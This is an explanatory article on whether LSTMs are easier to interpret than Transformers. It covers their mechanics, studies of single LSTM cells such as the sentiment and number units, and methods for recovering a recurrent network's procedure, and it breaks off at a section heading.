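# Are LSTMs Easier to Interpret than Transformers?

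## How do LSTMs and Transformers process a sequence, and what can be inspected in each?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s engineers used it widely for translation, speech recognition and text prediction. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It processes all positions of a text in parallel, without a running memory, and links them through attention, in which each position gathers information from others. Nearly all large language models today are Transformers or contain Transformer layers.

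Engineers specify how an LSTM or a Transformer learns, and then have to find out what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Some people expect the LSTM to be easier to interpret because its memory is one compact object that an observer can watch as it changes. Judging this requires knowing what each network computes.

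### Inside an LSTM

LSTMs belong to the recurrent networks, which update a state step by step along a sequence. Both they and Transformers receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the version that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, used, an LSTM layer has two inputs at step t. One is xₜ, the vector for the current token or the output of the layer below. The other is hₜ₋₁, the layer's own output from the step before. With zₜ standing for these two vectors joined end to end, the layer computes:

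- input gate: iₜ = σ(W₁zₜ + b₁)
- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₂zₜ + b₂)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W₃zₜ + b₃)
- candidate values: gₜ = tanh(W₄zₜ + b₄)
- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Training sets the weight matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state is the LSTM's memory. The forget gate controls what fraction of each old memory value is kept, the input gate controls how much of each new candidate value is added, and the output gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives as the hidden state.

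Suppose one cell holds 0.8, and at the next token its forget gate is 0.95, its input gate 0.1 and its candidate −0.5. The new cell value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.71. If the output gate is 0.2, the hidden state is 0.2 × tanh(0.71), or about 0.12. The cell has kept most of its value, but little of it reaches the hidden state, so someone who inspects only the hidden state could easily miss what the network is storing.

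If the cell state starts at zero, applying the update repeatedly makes it a sum with one term for each step so far. The term for step s is iₛ ⊙ gₛ multiplied by every forget gate since then. A forget gate that stays at 0.99, for example, leaves about 37% of a value after 100 steps. One can therefore calculate exactly how much of what entered any cell at one token remains at a later one. The sum does not explain why that value entered, because the gates and candidates at step s depend on hₛ₋₁ and therefore on everything that came earlier.

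### Inside a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first Transformer, a translation model with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. Most language models since then, including OpenAI's GPT-2, keep only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model in terms of its residual stream, the running vector at each position of the text. The stream starts as the token's vector plus information about the token's place in the sequence, which a network without recurrence would otherwise lack. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block to the stream, followed by the output of a feed-forward block.

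In the attention block, learned matrices turn the stream at each position into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up over all positions, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the block computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of positions, high when the query at one matches the key at the other. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because the scores otherwise tend to grow with d, and large scores leave training with almost no gradient to follow. Softmax turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights. Each position receives the average of the value vectors, weighted in these proportions.

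A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, because a single average would blur different kinds of information together. The first Transformer had eight heads in each layer. A head's attention pattern is the full table of weights it produces on one input. In a decoder, a causal mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the pattern is triangular.

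A head's attention pattern shows where it gathers information from, but not what it gathers. Ferrando and colleagues separate the two by grouping each head's matrices into two products. The query-key product determines the attention weights, and the output-value product determines what the head adds to the residual stream, given those weights.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. One can think of each neuron as a detector for some pattern in the stream, paired with a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds.

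A transformer computes its scores for the next token by multiplying the final stream by a matrix. Because the final stream is a sum, the scores split into contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. An analyst can therefore compute how much a particular head directly raised the score of a particular word. This split has limits, because a normalising step rescales the stream and a head may matter mostly through what later layers do with its output. An LSTM's scores don't split quite as cleanly, because every contribution to its memory passes through gates and a tanh before it reaches the output.

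Individual units give the LSTM an advantage in interpretability. Ferrando and colleagues point out that rotating the vectors in a purely linear part of a network and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the output unchanged, so no single coordinate there needs to mean anything. A function that acts on each number separately removes this freedom and makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. LSTM gates act on each cell separately, so the same argument supports inspecting cells one by one, but it does not support reading single coordinates of a Transformer's residual stream.

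### Step by step, or all positions at once

An LSTM passes the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, through σ and tanh to compute hₜ, so a computer must finish step 999 before it can start step 1,000, however many processors it has. In a Transformer, each layer needs only the outputs of the layer below, and the whole text is available during training. The hardware can therefore compute all 1,000 positions of a layer together and score 1,000 next-token predictions in one pass. The causal mask prevents each position from copying the next token, which it is supposed to predict.

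Vaswani and colleagues compare recurrent and self-attention layers on a text of n tokens. A recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations that grows with n, and a signal from the first token may have to cross n steps to reach the last. For self-attention, both numbers are constant, but the total computation grows with n², compared with n for recurrence. A Transformer can process existing text in parallel, but it generates new text one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

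Modern recurrent models such as Mamba simplify the recurrence so that they can be trained in parallel. Their state update is linear, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and a chain of linear updates can be combined in any grouping. Combining adjacent updates in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, covers 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. An LSTM's updates can't be combined directly in this way because they are nonlinear.

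Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, avoid computing the states one after another. They treat the updates at all steps as one large system of equations, guess every state at once, and improve the guesses with Newton's method. Each round of improvement is itself a linear recurrence, which the merging trick solves quickly. Three rounds were enough in all their cases, and the method was up to 665 times faster than computing the states in order. They used it to train adapted LSTMs with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as Transformers and Mamba2 models of similar size. The dense connections between units in a standard LSTM would make each Newton round take far too much computation, so they gave the cell a simpler structure and merged its input and forget gates.

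### Where the designs stand in 2026

LSTMs at that scale are still only a research result. Danieli and colleagues describe the Transformer as the de facto choice for sequence modelling, and Mamba-type models as a potential alternative at small to medium sizes. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that Mamba-type models are appealing because they need less memory and generate text faster. They transferred a Transformer of about a billion parameters into a Mamba-like model without attention, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 13.86 to 14.01.

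The larger change is towards hybrids, which alternate recurrent layers with a few layers of full attention. According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), recurrent layers track state over long texts efficiently, while full attention retrieves exact content that is hard to fit into a fixed-size state. The Qwen3-Next recipe, which the Qwen3.5 family later adopted, uses full attention in only every fourth layer (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). The Mellum2 developers found this recipe slower on short texts, which they attributed mostly to immature software. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, interleaves Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers (Kahawatungu, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*). On 30 November the research institute Ai2 released five open hybrids of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which Wiggers (2026),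 in *Introducing Olmicro*, presents as material for studying how language models learn.

The recurrent layers in the Qwen and Nvidia models are Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, not LSTMs. Their updates are linear in the state, so findings about LSTM cells may not carry over to them. Researchers also cannot study a hybrid's recurrent and attention layers in isolation. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when a hybrid retrieves something from earlier in a text, the recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers then use. Interpretability researchers have so far concentrated on Transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transferring interpretability methods to other architectures among the field's open problems.

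### How much there is to look at

For a 1,000-token text, the "medium" LSTM of Zaremba and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units, produces 2 × 650 × 1,000 = 1.3 million cell values. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention patterns for the same text. Under the causal mask, each pattern has 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 entries, for a total of about 72 million attention weights. This total doesn't include the values in the residual stream and the neurons.

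| Values computed on a 1,000-token text | Number |
|---|---|
| LSTM, cell states | 1.3 million |
| LSTM, cell states, hidden states, gates and candidates together | 7.8 million |
| GPT-2 small, attention weights | 72 million |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream (768 numbers wide, after each addition) | 19 million |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward neurons | 37 million |

Much of the gap comes from model size, since GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and the medium LSTM has about 20 million. On the same text, a two-layer Transformer with one head per layer would produce 1,001,000 attention weights, which is fewer than the LSTM's cell values. An LSTM with 7 billion parameters would produce far more values than the medium LSTM. The raw count therefore doesn't show which architecture is easier to interpret.

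Two differences would remain even if the models were the same size. First, the number of LSTM cell values grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the length, since every token pairs with every earlier one. Second, the LSTM carries much less information forward from one token to the next. Everything it retains from the first 1,000 tokens is in its current cell and hidden states, which total 2,600 numbers, whereas GPT-2 small keeps a key and a value for every head at every earlier position, about 18 million numbers. An observer therefore knows exactly where the LSTM stores what it retains from earlier tokens, but those 2,600 numbers may be hard to interpret, because a small state may have to represent many things in the same few cells.

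### Who says recurrent networks are easier to interpret

In *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Am8ryllis supports the claim with three reasons why large Transformers are hard to understand. They have no native sense of order and no well-defined state between tokens, their weights are continuous numbers, and their matrices are dense, so every input affects every output a little. A recurrent network, by contrast, takes tokens in order, so one can feed it a token and watch how the state changes.

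Only the complaint about order and state concerns the architecture, since an ordinary LSTM also has continuous weights and dense matrices. To address these, Am8ryllis proposes reducing every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and every activation to a single bit, then treating the whole network as a logic circuit that software can simplify. Am8ryllis is therefore mostly defending a special kind of recurrent network that nobody had yet built at a competitive size, and warns at the start of the post that it may overstate the case.

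One commenter thought recurrent networks might well be more interpretable but disagreed with nearly everything else in the post. Charlie Steiner argued that coarser weights make it harder for a network to hold many features without interference between them. Vaniver, responding to a later comment by the post's author, objected that no architecture can remove all of the difficulty, because a model that predicts language well has to encode its complications, and a design too simple to hold them will predict worse. This seems to me the most serious objection, since it applies to any network good enough to be worth interpreting. In *All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies*, Am8ryllis has since described a fairly small recurrent language model made entirely of logic gates. The tools for analysing it are still being built.

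Audrey Tang made a similar claim in a recorded talk. Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine* introduces Tang as Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador. The claim was about power retention, a design from the company Manifest AI that can replace the attention in an existing Transformer after some retraining. TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* mentions one such conversion, a coding model with 3 billion parameters. Tang said that power retention, like recurrent networks and LSTMs, is much more mechanistically interpretable. Tang's reason was that its use of memory and electricity grows only linearly with the length of the text. Linear growth is a good reason to expect low running costs, but it is weak evidence of interpretability unless a memory that uses fewer resources is also easier to understand,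 and Tang gave no evidence that it is.

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer, instead suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. They had seen that different heads performed different tasks and that many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of a sentence, and they gave examples of attention patterns as support. Both camps started from something visible in their preferred design, either the LSTM's state or the Transformer's attention weights.

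### What counts as having read a network

Something visible can mislead, so researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which match what the model computed. Suppose a program labels a film review negative and a display highlights the word "terrible". Most readers would find that convincing, but if the program gives the same label with the same confidence after someone deletes the word, the highlight was unfaithful. Ferrando and colleagues describe this deletion test as a general method that estimates a token's importance by removing it, running the model again, and measuring the change in the output's probability.

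A common tool for inspecting a network's internal activity is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a given property from the activations. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects using only an LSTM's cell state, then the cell state contains that information, but the LSTM may not use it. A powerful enough probe can even compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe how probing produced many such findings between 2016 and 2019, and they urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

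Interventions give stronger evidence. In an ablation, researchers remove a part's activity, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and observe how the output changes. This method is imprecise because the removal can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and other parts may compensate. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and copy one part's activity from the second run into the first. If the prediction moves from "are" towards "is", that part carried the subject's number and the model was using it. Both methods work on either architecture. The target can be a cell at one step in an LSTM or a head at one position in a Transformer.

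Even a successful patch may explain only one part of the process. Barez and colleagues relate that in the mid-2010s, researchers looking through recurrent networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Finding a neuron that tracks quotation marks reveals one thing the network stores, but not how the network detects the mark, which other parts of the network use the neuron's value, or how the network produces the next character. An account of the whole procedure has to explain all of that and pass a harder test. The behaviour should survive when a researcher ablates everything outside the account, and fail when the researcher ablates the parts inside it.

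## What do individual cells in an LSTM represent?

Much of the LSTM's reputation for being easy to interpret comes from a few individual cells. The best known track quotation marks, the sentiment of a review and the grammatical number of a subject. Researchers found them between 2015 and 2019 in models that are small by current standards. The largest had roughly 80 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small.

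### Quotation marks, brackets and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of either Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). The networks had one to three layers, each with 64 to 512 cells, and the single-layer ones had between 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters. To interpret a cell, the researchers coloured each character of a passage by the cell's value and looked for patterns by eye.

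One cell's value started high after each line break and fell steadily until the next, so it tracked line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside the brackets after an "if", or inside comments, and the value of another rose with indentation depth. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesised that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

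The networks' predictions are consistent with this. The LSTM predicted line breaks and brackets, which depend on distant text, much better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters. But nobody altered a cell to see whether the predictions changed, so the colouring shows only what the cells' activity correlates with.

The paper doesn't report what share of cells its authors could interpret. In a May 2015 blog post on similar networks, Karpathy put the share at about 5%, which would be about 26 cells in a layer of 512. That figure is an impression from looking at coloured text, and Karpathy called some of the post's conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

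### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger network on 82 million Amazon reviews for about a month. It had a single layer of 4,096 units (a unit is one cell with its gates) and predicted text one byte at a time. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input changes how the previous hidden state feeds into the gates.

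After training the network, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews, took the final cell state for each, and trained a linear classifier to separate positive reviews from negative ones. One unit's weight in the classifier stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

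The researchers also held the unit at 1 while the network generated text, and the network produced praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers. When they held it at −1, the network produced complaints, such as one about a package that arrived blank, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. These samples are good evidence that the unit influences what the network writes, but the researchers didn't measure how often fixing its value produced the intended sentiment.

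It is still unclear why an LSTM would represent sentiment in a single unit. Radford and colleagues suggested that the LSTM's cell-by-cell gating might be a cause. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment in Transformers. LSTMs are therefore not unique in representing sentiment compactly, though they may be unique in aligning that representation with one unit.

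### What happens without the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the same network's final cell state, with and without the sentiment unit. They used three sets of short reviews and the longer IMDB reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
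|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most were more accurate than the sentiment unit.

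A cell can predict sentiment well by itself and still add little to what the other cells provide together. Suppose each of 100 cells has a signal of 0.2 after a positive review and −0.2 after a negative one, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One such cell would classify only 58% of reviews correctly. Summing all 100 gives a signal of 20 and noise with a standard deviation of 10, which raises accuracy to about 98%. A dedicated cell with a signal of 1.4 and the same noise as any other cell would reach 92% by itself, but deleting it from the full set of 101 would lower accuracy only from about 99% to 98%. The noise in real cells is correlated, so combining them improves accuracy less than in this example.

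An LSTM can easily copy information from one cell to others, because what a cell adds to the hidden state can affect all the other cells at the next step. A cell can therefore track a property closely, and even influence the network's output, without being the only place where the network stores that property.

The deletion test is also limited, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The LSTM itself still ran with the unit in place, so the other units may have gotten some of their sentiment information from it. The result refutes the claim that nearly all the information is in one unit, but it doesn't contradict the finding that forcing the unit's value changes the text.

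They also found that the final state depends heavily on the last few words. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, accuracy with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word barely affected accuracy on the longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten reduced it to about 50%. Averaging the cell states over the whole review largely removed the problem, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on the unaltered short reviews. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is narrower than the sentiment of the whole review.

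Researchers on image recognition had a similar dispute. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to its importance for the network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that removing one selective unit can badly hurt accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) noted that removing units one at a time can give misleading results when units are redundant. These points also apply to LSTMs, where what a removal appears to show depends on whether the test isolates the cases where the cell matters.

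### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested how an LSTM tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. They studied a word-level LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It had about 72 million parameters, fewer than 7 million of them in the LSTM layers. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "The boy near the cars", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests.

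Removing unit 776 hurt performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on those with singular subjects. "Little change" in the table means a drop of less than 10%.

| Start of sentence | Correct verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys | greet | 100% | little change | little change |
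| The boy near the cars | greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars | greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Without the relevant unit, the network did no better than the 50% expected from guessing when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

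The gate values show how unit 988 keeps "singular" in memory while the network reads the plural noun "cars". The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues recorded. The cell holds 0.4 before the network reads "boy".

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.88 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.40 | −0.70 | −1.14 |
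| the | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −1.13 |
| cars | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −1.10 |

At "boy", the low forget gate clears the old content and the high input gate writes a negative value, which represents a singular subject in this unit. The forget gate then stays near 1, and the input gate closes one word late, perhaps because the subject could still turn out to be a compound noun. At "cars", the candidate value is very different, but the input gate lets in only 2% of it.

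The output gate opens when the verb is expected. If the gate's value is 0.9, the unit outputs 0.9 × tanh(−1.10), or about −0.72. The unit's output weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs. If they are −1 for "greets" and 1 for "greet", the unit raises the score of "greets" by 0.72 and lowers the score of "greet" by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about four.

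Lakretz and colleagues also found part of what controls these gates. The cell of unit 1150 stays positive from the subject to its verb, even when another verb comes between them, and drops right afterwards. The unit has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally strong negative connections to their input gates, so while it is active, the number units keep their stored values. This comes closer to an explanation than a coloured passage does, because it links a stored value to the parts that protect it and the words it affects. It does not explain how unit 1150 detects the stretch from subject to verb. The other units that followed sentence structure had no easily interpretable behaviour.

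As with sentiment, other units also carried information about number. Ten other units in the second layer carried the number of the most recent noun, so they switch to plural at "cars". This explains why the network needed neither unit 776 nor unit 988 for "The boy greets".

### Re-examining the number units

Removing units one at a time can miss units that work together, and testing every combination is infeasible, since 1,300 units form about 118 billion groups of four. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid et al., 2021) studied the same LSTM using a method that learns which few units to overwrite, and with what values, to make the wrong verb form more likely than the right one. A penalty discouraged changes to the network's other predictions.

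De Cao and colleagues reversed the network's choice of verb in 99.3% of cases by overwriting an average of 3.3 units at every word. Unit 776 was among those units in all 25 runs, and unit 988 in 44% of them. Units 79 and 498, both in the first layer, also appeared in every run, though Lakretz and colleagues had missed them. When De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, about five units were enough to reverse 88.8% of choices, and neither 776 nor 988 was among them. They suggested that these units start the memory and others hold it. The mechanism is therefore as sparse as Lakretz and colleagues reported, but it includes more units than the two they named. Five newly trained copies of the model gave nearly the same figures.

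In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In every model, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. The same gate pattern appeared in 19 of the 20, but the models encoded number in different ways. Seven used a single unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Grammatical gender also depended on about three units.

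They then used the mechanism to predict a failure. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to remember that "farmer" is singular until it reaches "watches", while also remembering that "boy" is singular for "knows". Because so few units can do this, they expected the network to get the inner verb wrong. It did, scoring below chance, while Italian speakers scored above chance. Correctly predicting a new error is much stronger evidence for an interpretation of single cells than matching examples already seen.

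Other functions are harder to attribute to a few units. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) identified ten "integrator" units among the 650 in one layer of a word-level LSTM. Removing them lowered the probability of the correct word at the end of a sentence more than removing ten random units did, but the effect was modest, and the paper describes the analysis as preliminary.

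### A network with mostly readable channels

The network with the highest share of readable parts is a convolutional LSTM trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A convolutional LSTM applies the same small set of weights at every square of the board. This one has three layers with 32 hidden-state channels each, and a channel holds one number for every square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and could label 75 of them, or 78%. Most of the labels concern future movement, such as "a box on this square will go right".

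The researchers tested the labels by editing the channels. Erasing the information that the 59 channels for planned paths carried over from the previous step cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movement made the player take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of trials. Editing the channels for the player's own movement worked in only 53.2% of trials, partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Labelling the channels automatically gave similar results on four more networks.

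The difference between 78% and Karpathy's 5% is probably due in large part to the task. A Sokoban network has to represent walls, boxes, targets and four directions, and each channel is laid out like the board, so an observer can compare the two square by square. The cells in a language model have no such layout, and the text they respond to can vary in far more ways.

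## Can the whole procedure of a recurrent network be recovered?

Labels on a Sokoban network's channels tell an observer what the network stores, but not how it arrives at a plan. Explaining the procedure means explaining how each state leads to the next, and in a recurrent network a single function does this at every step:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is everything the network carries forward, which in an LSTM includes both the cell state and the hidden state. F uses the same weights at every step, and h has a fixed number of dimensions. Anyone who understood F on every state the network can reach would understand what the network does with a text of any length. Some researchers treat the network as a dynamical system, in which the state is a point moving through space under a fixed rule. Others treat it as a state machine and try to list its states and the inputs that lead from one to another.

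### Finding the states that barely change

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Individual units looked inscrutable when plotted over time, so the researchers analysed each network's state as a whole.

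They first looked for fixed points, states that stay almost the same when the network receives no input. To find them, they started from many states that the network visits in use and adjusted each one to minimise

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. This gave about 500 states with q below 10⁻⁸. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, these states lay along a single curve, with positive verdicts towards one end and negative verdicts towards the other.

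The second step was to replace F near each fixed point with a linear approximation. If Δh is the state's small distance from the fixed point, then

Δhₜ ≈ A Δhₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

The matrix A describes how a small change in the old state alters the new one, and B does the same for the incoming word x. The word's remaining effect k steps later is AᵏBx.

The third step was to find which effects last. A matrix such as A has directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only multiplies a vector by a number λ. After k steps, the multiplier is λᵏ, so an effect along such a direction fades the same way a cell's value does under a constant forget gate. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, 84% of an effect would survive with λ = 0.999, but only 17% with λ = 0.99. In the trained LSTM, information lasted around 1,000 tokens along the most persistent direction and around 100 along the next two, and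 it faded faster along the rest.

The most persistent direction ran along the curve of fixed points. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along it, words like "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Mathematicians call this a line attractor, where a state off the line returns to it and a state on the line stays where it is. The LSTM therefore kept a running tally of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in all four architectures and on three datasets. For a task with more classes, the tally needs more dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the attractor is a triangle for three classes and the equivalent shape in N − 1 dimensions for N classes.

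A tally ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". On these datasets, though, there wasn't much more to explain. A classifier that sees only which words occur scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB it scored 88.5%, better than any of the recurrent networks. The linear approximation also can't replace the network. It is off by about 10% at each step, the errors build up over a review, and it classifies much less accurately than the LSTM.

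*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied the missing part using an artificial task in which "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens the sentiment of the next word. The trained network again had a line attractor, and each modifier was associated with additional directions whose effects fade quickly.

Fixed points are less useful when a network doesn't settle. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks to switch at random between a few modes of output. Without input, each network settled into one fixed point, which gave no information about the modes. With random input, the state circled in loops, lingering in some regions and moving quickly between them. Torre and colleagues had to measure how the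 state moves under noise to trace these jumps to a small set of "kick neurons". They confirmed the neurons' role by intervening on them.

### Turning a network into a state machine

A finite automaton has a limited number of states, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol, and an output for each state. For example, an automaton with two states can detect whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s by switching states only when it reads a 1.

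van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched a recurrent network of 100 units learn this task from all strings of up to ten symbols. After each round of training they listed the network's hidden states and the transitions between them. At first the list grew into a tree, with separate states for different strings. Then, as the error on the training strings reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite automaton remained. At that point the network started to classify strings of any length correctly, and it still did so at 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged were pairs for which every possible continuation had the same correct answers, so the network lost nothing by treating them as one.

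There is also a theoretical reason to expect such automata. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language must organise its states to match the automaton. Researchers had been trying to extract automata since the early 1990s by grouping similar hidden states into clusters, but clustering requires someone to choose how finely to divide the states before knowing what the network does.

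Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided that choice with L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. One is whether a given string belongs to the language. The trained network answers that directly. The other is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, which string it gets wrong. Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues answered it indirectly:

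1. They divide the network's state space into a few regions, which gives a second, rough automaton.
2. They search for a string on which the two automata disagree, and run the network on it.
3. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton. If the rough one is wrong, they split one of its regions in two.
4. They repeat this until the automata agree or time runs out.

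On the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules such as "never three 0s in a row", the method recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on randomly generated automata with ten states and three symbols. The extracted automata agreed with these networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method that cut each dimension of the state space in half often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

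The method broke down on more complicated behaviour. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, because that requires counting without limit. With each counterexample, L* added one more level of nesting to its automaton, and extraction from an LSTM trained on brackets ended at depth eight. Another LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within the time limit, L* reached an automaton with 134 states, which agreed with the network little more often than chance.

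Despite the email failure, the method's search for counterexamples revealed that the supposedly perfect network accepted "25.net" as an email address. The network had learned a more elaborate rule than the intended one, and ordinary testing had missed it. Comparing a network with even a bad state machine can therefore help find errors. However, an extracted automaton describes only which inputs lead to which outputs, and doesn't explain how the gates and weights produce the transitions.

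### Addition on a circle

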